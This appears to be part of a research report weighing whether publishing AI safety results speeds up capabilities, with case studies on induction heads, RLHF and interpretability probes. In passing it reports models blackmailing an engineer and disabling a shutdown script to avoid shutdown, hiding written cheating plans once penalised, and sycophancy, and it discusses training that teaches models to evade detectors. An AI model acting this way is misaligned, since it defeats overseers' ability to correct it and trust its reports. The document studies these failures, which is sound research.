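### One decision and a policy for the whole field

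An author deciding whether to publish one result can treat the speed of both fields as fixed. A policy that everyone in the safety field follows changes that field's speed, so its effect can be much larger than the sum of the effects estimated for each decision separately.

Duplication is the simplest reason. Suppose five safety groups each need the same one-unit result. If the first group to find it publishes, the field does one unit of work. If they all keep their work secret, the field does five, and the extra four take about 35 hours at 1,000 units a year. *MACC* (2026) describes the same waste in science generally and warns that large numbers of uncoordinated AI agents could add to it.

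Safety groups that agree to withhold an idea can also keep it secret when one author acting alone couldn't, as in Shevlane and Dafoe's argument about groups that expect one another to publish. If every safety group withholds the idea, capabilities researchers have to wait until someone outside the safety field finds it.

The previous section's rough estimate was that safety output might fall by 10% if the field withheld a fifth of its results. Eight years of work would then take almost 11 months longer. To make up for this, the policy would have to delay dangerous capabilities by the same amount, which means slowing the capabilities field by about 15% if it has five years of work left. Withholding one-off results could hardly do that, since each saves the capabilities field only a few minutes. The withheld results would have to include one or more opening results that the capabilities field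 would have come to depend on and would not soon have found for itself.

A narrower policy would need to slow capabilities far less to offset the loss to safety. If the field withheld only one result in 100 and the loss shrank in proportion, safety would lose about 15 days, and slowing capabilities by 0.8% would offset that. The loss would probably shrink less than proportionally, because the withheld results would be among the most useful, but the required slowdown would still be much smaller than under a broader policy.

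Gooen and Shovelain's second model shows why someone might still want a strict policy. In it, a venture must complete friendly AI before the rest of the world completes general AI. By their figures, 2,000 units of friendly AI research and 200 units of general AI research remain. If the rest of the world does ten units of general AI research a year and no friendly AI research, it will finish in 20 years, so the venture must do at least 100 units of friendly AI research a year even if it leaks nothing. Each unit of general AI research that it leaks per year raises that requirement by ten units a year.

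| Venture's safety research a year | General AI research it can leak a year | Safety research needed for each unit leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | none | no leak allowed |
| 105 units | 0.5 units | 210 units |
| 200 units | 10 units | 20 units |

The venture's projects would each pass, if judged individually, with ten units of safety research for each unit of general AI research. But a venture that is only just fast enough needs 210 units of safety research for each unit of general AI research, because its work also has to make up for everything the rest of the world does. A venture that works more slowly than 100 units a year will lose even if it keeps every secret.

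The model assumes that the venture can keep secrets without slowing down, and that its research and the rest of the world's don't affect each other's speed. Secrecy that cut a venture's output from 105 units a year to 95 would turn a narrow success into a failure. A venture that could do 200 units a year openly would have a larger margin, but only if openness leaked fewer than ten units a year to everyone else.

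## What happened when capabilities researchers took up safety results?

Before publishing a safety result, an author can only guess at the follow-up work that will determine whether a larger field gets more out of it. Two safety results, RLHF and the discovery of induction heads (a mechanism inside language models), are old enough that this follow-up work is on record. Capabilities researchers used both and cited the original work.

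### What induction heads are

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. In a transformer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If a news story mentions "Dr Okafor" and "Dr" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next.

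Two heads in different layers do this together. The earlier one adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Okafor" carries a record of "Dr". When "Dr" appears again, the later one, the induction head, attends to the token carrying that record and raises the probability of "Okafor" coming next. Olsson and colleagues identified such heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, where a model can't rely on phrases it memorised in training.

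"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict a text better as it reads more of it. The researchers followed 34 transformers through training, and in those with more than one layer, the heads formed just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability. For large models, they had mainly correlational evidence, and they called their evidence as a whole preliminary.

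The team worked at Anthropic and gave safety as its motive. It hoped that reverse-engineering networks would help people deal with safety problems more systematically and anticipate new ones. It also thought that closely studying one sudden change during training might teach researchers something about dangerous abilities that appear suddenly too.

### How the finding became a design target

Less than ten months later, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used the finding to design a kind of language model that needs less computation. Attention lets each token draw on every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state-space model instead reads the text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size. This takes much less computation on long texts, but such models had been noticeably worse at language than transformers.

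Fu and colleagues looked for the reason with two small tests. In the induction-head test, the model reads 30 tokens in which a special marker appears partway through and again at the end, and it has to produce the token that followed the marker the first time. In the associative recall test, the model reads pairs of letters and numbers and has to give the number paired with a particular letter. These tests were a natural choice because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning.

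| Type of layer | Induction-head test | Associative recall test | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | not applicable |
| S4D, an older state-space layer | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another older one | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3, the new layer | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The perplexity figures come from models with about 125 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

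Fu and colleagues concluded that the older layers lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens that are far apart. They designed H3 to supply both:

output = Q ⊙ D(S(K) ⊙ V)

- Q, K and V are three different transformations of the input.
- S is a state-space model that shifts tokens along one step at a time, so the layer can see what has just gone before.
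- D is a state-space model that can hold on to information for the rest of the text.
- ⊙ multiplies two signals element by element, which lets the layer compare tokens.

H3 closed most of the gap with transformers. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest beat the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6 against 20.6. At 2.7 billion parameters, a hybrid had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large collection of text, compared with 5.7 for a transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

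The safety finding contributed less to the H3 hybrid's performance than to H3 itself. A hybrid built from Gated State Spaces, which had done little better than chance on the induction-head test, reached 19.8. A layer that was poor at induction was therefore enough to get four-fifths of the H3 hybrid's one-point advantage over the transformer.

Two months after H3, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) removed attention altogether in *Hyena Hierarchy*. Hyena alternates long convolutions, which combine information from across the whole text, with multiplications that depend on the input. Poli and colleagues chose among designs using recall and induction tests that they described as grounded in mechanistic interpretability, and made the tests harder by enlarging the vocabulary. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation. It ran 100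 times as fast as optimised attention on texts of 64,000 tokens.

Hyena's designers had tested it on associative recall, but their approach had a weakness in that skill. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) cites evidence that designs built from convolutions and multiplications struggle to learn associative recall as efficiently as attention does, both on real text and in synthetic tests. A small test can therefore help designers identify a problem without showing that they have solved it.

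Other capabilities researchers tried to improve attention itself. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form an induction head, and *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) proposes a small change that makes one layer enough.

The most influential successor, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), credited the induction-head task and a second task, selective copying, with the intuition behind its main idea. Earlier state-space models used the same rule to update the summary for every token. Mamba lets each token affect the rule, so the model can keep a name and discard filler. Gu and Dao also reused part of H3's structure. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. On the induction-head task, Mamba still answered correctly in sequences of more than a million tokens.

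### Did these designs reach widely used models?

By 2026, capabilities researchers had built much larger hybrid models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the chip company NVIDIA that combine many layers of Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, with only a few attention layers. The smallest model produces text 3.3 times as fast as a transformer of similar size when it reads 8,000 tokens and writes 16,000. The largest, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as the biggest H3 hybrid. NVIDIA kept the combination for the next generation, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

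Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use a more distant relative. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), three of every four attention-type layers in these models are Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, and the fourth is ordinary attention. The models therefore need only about a quarter of the usual memory for storing those tokens. Removing the Gated DeltaNet layers raises perplexity more than 35,000-fold, compared with about 82-fold for removing the ordinary attention layers, but there are three times as many Gated DeltaNet layers.

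Developers have mostly combined these designs with attention rather than replacing it. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 model releases from 14 families. It found that developers increasingly mixed different kinds of layer but hadn't settled on one design, and that the best open models still had some way to look up individual earlier tokens. Several leading laboratories don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether their models use these designs.

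The table shows how long each step took, counting from the publication of the induction-heads paper in March 2022.

| Step | Date | Months after the finding |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | December 2022 | 9 |
| Hyena | February 2023 | 11 |
| Mamba | December 2023 | 21 |
| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | 33 |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | 45 |

The early users were mostly small academic groups. Stanford researchers played a large part in both H3 and Hyena, and Gu and Dao were at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton. The capabilities field's size may have mattered more later, when companies had the money and engineers to train these designs at hundreds of times the original scale. Safety researchers also had nearly four years to use the finding before it reached Nemotron 3, however indirectly.

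### Would they have come anyway?

Much of this work had other origins. Fu and colleagues credit the associative recall test to a machine-learning paper from 2016, so capabilities researchers already had a close substitute for the induction-head test. State-space models and more efficient forms of attention also existed before 2022, and companies had a strong reason to improve them because long texts were costly to process.

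Gated DeltaNet shows how an architecture can mix ideas from separate lines of work. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) combined Mamba-2's way of forgetting with the delta rule, which corrects one stored association without changing the others. The delta rule dates from 1960, and researchers had applied it to language models by 2021. In a test of finding a passkey in 8,000 tokens of text, Mamba-2 succeeded 30.4% of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8%, and an older design with the delta rule but no forgetting 98.8%. On this test at least, the ability to recall came from work on the delta rule, which did not draw on the safety finding.

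Mamba also did not copy the mechanism that Olsson and colleagues had found. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) traced how small models solve associative recall. Attention uses induction, which first links each value to its key and then looks up that link. Mamba retrieves the answer directly, without that intermediate step. Its designers seem to have used the finding mainly as a reason to work on recall.

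Models with fixed-size summaries are still weak at recall. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) finds that they are particularly bad at the matching step that induction heads depend on. They can learn to recall a great deal when researchers train them on recall directly, but ordinary language training doesn't reliably teach them to do it. This helps explain why developers keep some attention layers.

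So companies would probably have ended up with similar hybrids without the induction-heads paper, perhaps some months later. The paper gave researchers confidence that a toy test measured something important about real language models, and without it they might have spent longer on designs that couldn't recall earlier text. Even if the paper saved them six months, dangerous capabilities wouldn't arrive six months sooner, because handling long texts with less compute is only one of many factors in AI progress.

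### Two readings of the same case

*Interpretability externalities case study* cites H3 and Hyena as real evidence that understanding networks can advance capabilities. It predicts that the two papers won't shorten timelines much, and describes such designs as unlikely to become the state of the art. But it presents the case as a reason to take the risks of publishing more seriously, because the worry had seemed mostly theoretical until then.

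Someone who co-wrote the earlier post on publishing mechanistic interpretability replied that researchers had often credited interpretability for capability advances, but that, as far as the commenter knew, none of these advances had contributed to the leading models or lasted as models grew. The commenter cited the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which use more computing power tend to beat clever designs, but conceded that one success could matter a great deal. Because so few advances last, a single failure also tells us little about the next attempt.

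The critics' reading has held up better on scale. Mamba-2 layers now run in a 550-billion-parameter model, so the reply that nothing in this line has lasted is no longer true. It is still reasonable to reply that interpretability has made no decisive difference to the leading models. Nobody has shown that it did, and the older origins of recall tests and the delta rule are evidence that it didn't.

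Another commenter in the same discussion claimed that by 2023, papers that used interpretability for capabilities far outnumbered and outclassed those that used it for alignment. The only new alignment method the commenter could name was activation addition, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Others suggested more examples, including a similar technique that came out of interpretability work on a model trained to play the board game Othello, and a method for editing facts stored in a network.

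The claim was an impression, and nobody in the discussion counted the papers. It may also have been too early to judge. Someone arguing against the H3 critic said that much interpretability research aims at a thorough understanding of networks, so it is unfair to fault it for not yet producing methods. But if a field needs many years to help alignment, capabilities researchers have many years to find uses for its results first.

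Another reply was that counting uses may be the wrong comparison. If there are many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, whereas a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be extremely valuable. This applies the proportional argument to ideas instead of people. It would justify publication only if interpretability eventually supplied such an approach.

Research on induction heads has so far helped safety researchers understand models more than make them safer. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling induction heads reduced two small models to chance on a pattern-prediction task, while disabling the same number of other heads did little harm. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time a simplified model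 needs to form an induction head grows with the square of the text's length. Results like these may help researchers predict when abilities will appear, but they don't yet make any deployed model safer.

### RLHF from robots to chatbots

RLHF had much larger and more direct effects on both fields. Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula. People compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices:

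chance that a person prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r is the score the reward model gives each clip. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The system then practises on its own to earn high scores, while people compare more clips to keep the reward model accurate. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

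OpenAI's safety researchers then applied the method to language, first to summarization and later to a general assistant. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from a model ten times its size that had only imitated human-written summaries.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 continued text fluently but often ignored what the user wanted. About 40 contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked its answers so that the team could train a reward model. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

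Raters judged how well the models answered the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers sent, so their preference for the small model doesn't show that it knew more than one over a hundred times its size. Training with human feedback made the models worse at some standard tests, such as translation, until the team mixed in more of the original training. But RLHF also made their answers more useful, which is what customers pay for, and for the largest model it took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

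Safety benefited from the same training. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. It made things up about half as often when it had to work only from a supplied text. It also produced less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. RLHF also gave researchers real failures to study. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people sometimes prefer a convincing answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so a model trained on their choices may learn to agree with people even when they are wrong.

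The method took under five years to get from simulated robots to InstructGPT, and less than another year to reach ChatGPT in November 2022. Publication had little effect on how quickly OpenAI used it, because the people who developed it for language models worked there, so withholding the papers could have slowed only OpenAI's competitors.

### Christiano's assessment and the objections to it

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, defended his early work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought researchers could hardly make progress on harder alignment problems before trying the simple solution. An obvious next problem, how to train a system whose actions people can't judge, is much easier to study once a method that relies on their judgment works. He didn't think further work on RLHF was automatically good for safety.

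On timelines, Christiano argued that RLHF had so far made little difference to companies' profits, because imitating good human answers worked nearly as well and developers could fix many obvious faults in cruder ways. He expected RLHF to become more important, but he also expected it to become more certain that someone else would develop it. He added that avoiding RLHF would only delay when people noticed what language models could do. Progress might then be faster and more abrupt, at a time when a slowdown would be more valuable.

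Good evidence supports part of this. The 2017 paper built on earlier methods for learning from people's preferences. Google researchers had also shown companies a way to make a language model follow instructions without RLHF, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They trained a model on existing language tasks rewritten as instructions, and it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tests when neither model saw worked examples.

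Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that Christiano had overlooked ChatGPT. He thought it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and he compared the effect to extra investment in capabilities on the order of $10 billion. If RLHF made ChatGPT possible, then a safety technique helped start the biggest acceleration in the field's history.

Christiano answered that RLHF had made only a modest difference to the quality of OpenAI's models. He thought ChatGPT spread because it was easy to use, because people could talk to it directly, and because they hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. The InstructGPT results only partly support him. Models fine-tuned only on human-written answers did better than GPT-3, but raters preferred the models trained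 with RLHF. Even a small difference in quality can matter to a product that spreads by word of mouth.

The disagreement is about how much later a similar chatbot would have appeared. Suppose that RLHF brought the boom forward by six months, and that capabilities research moves twice as fast during the boom as before it. The field then gains six months' worth of work at the old speed, so dangerous capabilities arrive three months earlier. RLHF would have improved the safety margin only if it saved safety researchers more than three months. If a rival would have released a comparable chatbot six weeks later, RLHF would have needed to save them only about three weeks. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the people and money that ChatGPT's success brought to safety research.

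Another objection is that RLHF makes a model look safer than it is. It removes visible bad behaviour, so developers and the public may worry less about hidden problems that remain. People who hold this view count much of the apparent benefit as a harm. The objection is hard to test because training that might hide a dangerous motive also removes a lot of ordinary harmful behaviour.

Developments since 2023 have made Christiano's estimate look less secure. Companies now use reinforcement learning for much more than training models to give answers that human raters prefer. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* describes training on competition mathematics, coding and the use of software tools, where a program can often check the answer. Laboratories may have learned how to run reinforcement learning on large language models partly through RLHF. On the other hand, reinforcement learning is an old idea that had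 already succeeded in games, and companies had good reason to try it on mathematics and code even without RLHF.

RLHF probably brought commercial chatbots forward somewhat and gave safety researchers their most widely used method. Christiano's argument that others would have developed it anyway is stronger over longer periods. But the argument also applies to the benefits, since safety researchers would eventually have got the method from someone else.

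### Using interpretability to train models

In a more recent case, *Features as Rewards* (2026), researchers at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, tried to make Google's open model Gemma 3 invent fewer facts. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to estimate whether a claim in an answer was false. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correcting or withdrawing doubtful claims, basing the rewards on the probes' estimates.

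The company reported that a 12-billion-parameter version became 58% less likely to make false claims, with no loss on standard tests. The trained model was running with the probes, which kept flagging doubtful claims as it wrote, so the training alone accounts for only part of the reduction. Fewer invented facts make a model both safer and easier to sell, so safety and capabilities researchers can each count the improvement as progress in their own field.

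Critics objected to the method more than to the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz later called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". A model trained this way might still accurately represent which of its claims are false, but in a form that the probes no longer detect. It would make fewer mistakes, but developers would lose a way to catch deception.

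OpenAI researchers had seen something similar in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). When they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat on coding tasks, it sometimes kept cheating but stopped writing the plans down. The penalty applied to written reasoning, which a model can change more easily than its internal activity, so the result is at best suggestive evidence about probes.

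Goodfire tried to reduce the danger by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's answers. This meant the new model couldn't improve its score just by rearranging its internal activity, but it could still learn to write false claims that the probes wouldn't flag. The experiment also dealt with factual errors in a fairly small model, so its success is little evidence that the safeguard would hold against a capable system with a reason to deceive.

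Even without interpretability, developers could have reduced invented facts by checking claims against a search engine or asking another model to judge them. The main potential advantage of probes is lower cost. The case is too recent to show whether large laboratories will adopt the method. If they do, its effect on safety will depend heavily on whether probes still work on a model after developers have used them to train it.

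### What three chosen cases can show

This section includes these three cases because someone visibly used a safety result in each. A paper that capabilities researchers read and ignored leaves no trace of that decision, so it doesn't become a case study. If capabilities researchers took up ten of every 1,000 safety papers, someone who studied three of those ten would find uptake every time, although the true rate would be 1%. The cases show that safety results can reach large commercial models, but an author can't use them to estimate how likely the next paper is to do so.

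A laboratory can use a published idea in a private model without telling anyone, so known cases undercount private use. But choosing only successes exaggerates how often papers are useful. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

Citations can also overstate a paper's influence, because researchers like to connect their work to admired papers and may cite one that made little difference to what they did. Gu and Dao stated that research on induction heads influenced Mamba, but only they could say whether they would have had the same idea without it.

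A better study would trace what both fields did with every safety paper from 2022, or a random sample of them, over the next four years. Researchers would have to count failures as carefully as successes and ask engineers about uses that no paper records. Comparing the results with those for similar papers from outside the safety field would also help show how much capabilities researchers would have found for themselves.

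## For which kinds of results does each effect dominate?

The kind of result a safety paper contains may indicate how likely it is to help capabilities researchers, which an author can't judge from the recorded cases. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, suggests a rough ranking for interpretability. Hobbhahn and Chan thought foundational insights had the most potential for harm, because they can lead to major changes in how engineers design or train networks. Detection methods such as probes seemed less risky to them, and more evidence for a known finding, such as one more circuit inside a network, seemed to carry very little risk.

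Hobbhahn and Chan relied largely on intuition, and they ranked results by potential harm, not by how much safety researchers would lose if the results were withheld. The two rankings could differ, because a risky result may also be the most valuable one the field produces that year, while a harmless one may be worth very little.

### Basic findings about how networks learn or compute

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post from Nanda's team, describes a project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin on what a model learns when developers train it to do this. Venhoff and Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from and found that their predictions differed mostly at the starts of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model writes "Wait" and goes back over a step.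 When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the ordinary model was fairly good at carrying on from there.

Venhoff and Arcuschin then let the ordinary model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, so reasoning training seems largely to teach a model when to use skills it already has.

A safety researcher could build on this finding to study why a model changes course, and an engineer could look for a more efficient way to teach the timing. Neither gets much from the finding by itself, which makes it an opening result. The hybrid doesn't save the engineer any training, because it needs a finished reasoning model. The laboratories are better equipped to follow up on the finding, since they can test a new training method on a leading model and their interpretability teams get to study new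 models first.

Hobbhahn and Chan's example was superposition, the way a network packs more concepts into its internal activity than it has neurons. A breakthrough might make a model's computations far easier for researchers to read, but also cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. In a footnote, they guessed that a method for listing a network's concepts would help capabilities less than a deeper insight into how transformers combine them. Nanda thought a better understanding of superposition would be well worth any advance in capabilities it caused.

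The LessWrong post *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* distinguishes improvements within the current way of building AI from discoveries that replace it. Its author thought interpretability was poorly suited to producing such improvements but was less sure about such discoveries. The author could imagine capabilities researchers ignoring interpretability as an academic curiosity until one result plainly improved performance, and then taking up the whole subject. The author added that the rush might advance capabilities less than it appeared to, because the same people would otherwise have made progress by other means.

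The larger field's capacity to exploit results probably dominates for basic findings as a group, because a few of them account for most of the value and those few are easier to exploit with more computing power. This is a low-confidence judgment. Induction heads, the best-documented case, seem to have advanced capabilities only slightly. The smaller field's loss from withholding would dominate instead if laboratories usually made such findings soon anyway, or if the most useful follow-up work depended more on safety expertise than on large experiments.

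### Training methods

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions when researchers put them in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent this. Their most efficient dataset contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced harmful choices as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test.

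The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the full procedure, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The trained model made harmful choices about 1% of the time with that step and 19% of the time without it.

For another developer, this is mostly a one-off result, because it saves the work of finding out which data to use. Any company that trains its own models can apply it, and so can a safety researcher with an open model and a modest budget. But it protects the public only if companies adopt it. With training methods, the author often wants the capabilities field to use the result.

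A company wants its models to do what people ask, so it will often use an alignment method for its intended purpose. Steiner calls this inherent dual use. He contrasts it with the instrumental dual use of work such as robustness, which other people want for their own purposes. He finds inherent dual use less threatening, but thinks it can still do harm because better-behaved systems make it more profitable to build larger ones.

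Suppose a training method makes AI agents easier to sell, and the extra revenue speeds up capabilities research by 0.5%. If dangerous capabilities were otherwise five years away, they would arrive roughly nine days sooner. To make up for this, the method would have to save the safety field's 600 researchers the equivalent of nine days' work each, or about 15 person-years in total. That is plausible if several laboratories would otherwise each have spent years looking for the same method, but much less so for a small refinement.

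Stephen Casper, whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan also collected, pointed out that many techniques for making networks more interpretable also make them worse at their tasks. His examples include compression and adversarial training, in which a model trains on inputs designed to fool it. Casper thought it might be especially important to publish such work. This seems right, since a company has little reason to adopt a method that lowers performance, while safety researchers would lose all of its value if the author withheld it. The drop in performance may not last, though. Casper mentioned exceptions, including tools for editing models, and Hobbhahn and Chan knew of one design that made a network easier to interpret with almost no loss of performance.

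Training methods can also do harm without making any model more capable. *Position* (2026), a paper for the ICML conference, describes modern alignment methods as a toolkit for censors. A government that wants a chatbot to avoid a political subject can use the same techniques that train it to refuse dangerous requests. The safety margin doesn't include this harm, though an author might reasonably want to consider it.

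The small field's loss from withholding probably dominates for methods that mainly change how a model behaves in dangerous situations (moderate confidence). For methods that also make a model much better at paid work, as RLHF did, the larger field's exploitation may well dominate (low confidence). The case for publishing both kinds would be stronger if extra revenue barely changed the speed of research, and weaker if undependable behaviour were the main thing holding back sales of AI agents.

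### Software tools

Inspect is an open-source program from the UK's AI Safety Institute for testing AI models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that an international network of such institutes used it in a joint trial. They warn that general software for safety research could also help people advance capabilities, but they think it may add very little because AI developers already have so much software.

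A tool like Inspect, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, speeds up research generally, so its net effect depends on the percentage by which it speeds up each field. Suppose a quarter of safety researchers use it and each saves 2% of their time, which makes the safety field 0.5% faster. If eight years of safety work and five years of capabilities work remain, the tool would have to make the capabilities field 0.8% faster to cancel the benefit. That would require two in five capabilities researchers to save 2% of their time, which is unlikely for a tool with this purpose.

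It is less clear which effect dominates for tools used to study networks. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* argues that engineers try out changes so quickly that most interpretability tools are too slow to help them. Habryka countered that software that displays what is happening during training often shortens each round of experiments. The speed argument may also be weaker now, because an AI agent could run a slow tool after every experiment without taking up an engineer's time.

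A newer worry is that a laboratory could train agents with software that a safety group built to test them. Reinforcement learning requires tasks and a way to score them, and such software supplies both. The leading laboratories have their own systems for this, so smaller developers would benefit most.

For most software that safety researchers write, we can be fairly confident that the small field's loss from withholding it dominates. Everyone in the field can use a good published tool at once, and outsiders improve it for free. The exception would be software that makes training faster or cheaper, since nearly every capabilities researcher would have a reason to use it.

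### Detection methods such as probes

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reaches an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On one question, the probe predicted the answer with high confidence from the first step, although the model went on to write that it needed to recall a term. Developers who read a model's reasoning to catch bad intentions need to know when it is only for show.

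The same probe can save money. Once its prediction is confident, an engineer can stop the model's reasoning and make it answer immediately, a technique called early exit. Stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the model's performance. Stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, saved half the tokens and kept the same share of performance.

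Several other groups have done much the same. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) used a probe to estimate whether an intermediate answer is correct. *TERMINATOR* (2026) describes earlier work on that question as aimed mainly at understanding models, and presents its own probe as a practical way to stop their reasoning early. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used probes to determine when to stop reasoning on each problem. On every dataset that differed from the probes' training data, this method lost less accuracy than always stopping at the same point. The difference was largest in competition mathematics, where the reasoning is longest.

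Hobbhahn and Chan's low risk rating for probes therefore now looks too optimistic. They expected such methods to have few major implications, but reasoning models have since made every unnecessary token a cost. A laboratory's bill won't fall by as much as the token counts suggest, however. *SpecExit* (2025) reports that early-exit methods that interrupt a model with a phrase asking for its answer can need so much extra computation that shorter reasoning doesn't save a matching amount of time. It proposes reading the model's internal activity instead, so it is hardly evidence that such signals are useless to engineers.

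Suppose long reasoning takes up a quarter of a laboratory's research computing, and early exit cuts that by a fifth, freeing 5% of the total. If the laboratory can use this to speed up capabilities research by 1%, dangerous capabilities that were five years away arrive about 18 days sooner. But with so many groups working on early exit, somebody would probably have found the method within a few months anyway. If publication brings the method forward by only three months, dangerous capabilities arrive less than a day sooner.

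A probe that detects deception offers no such saving. Anyone can train one on an open model, but only a company's staff can run one on its private models, so withholding the method would keep it from the people best placed to use it. The probe remains a one-off result unless developers also use it to cut costs, which would make it a general speed-up.

The smaller field's loss from withholding results therefore probably dominates. Confidence in this is moderate for probes that detect deception and lower for probes that measure how sure a model is of its answer. The opposite would be true of a method that greatly cut the cost of training and that nobody else was close to finding.

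Developers can also use a detector as a training reward, as Goodfire did in *Features as Rewards* with a detector for invented facts. That experiment cut invented facts by 58%, partly by sampling 32 attempts and keeping the best. A model trained this way may learn to pass the detector while keeping the fault, and any published test carries the same risk.

### Evaluations and demonstrations of failure

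Demonstrations of failure give capabilities researchers little to exploit. In 2026 Anthropic published new examples of AI agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript. It wanted developers and testers to measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. An engineer learns from these examples that agents need better training, but not how to make them more capable.

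Publication also lets other people check what a failure means. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes tests in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its mathematics problems. Nanda's team read the model's reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutting down came before everything else, it always complied. If nobody outside the original group can see a demonstration, a mistaken interpretation of it may last for years.

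Publishing a reusable test has more complicated effects, because developers can train against it. Hobbhahn and Chan compared this to leaking a test set, the examples that researchers keep out of training to measure a model fairly. If developers train against every known test for deception, their models may avoid only the forms of deception that researchers have already thought of. This harms safety even if no model becomes more capable.

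Kutasov and colleagues showed how this can happen. Before trying the advice conversations, they trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI system behaving well in scenarios like those in the blackmail test. Harmful choices fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and more of these examples brought it to about 1%. But training on such scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits, so the developers had removed the warning sign while leaving most of the underlying problem in place.

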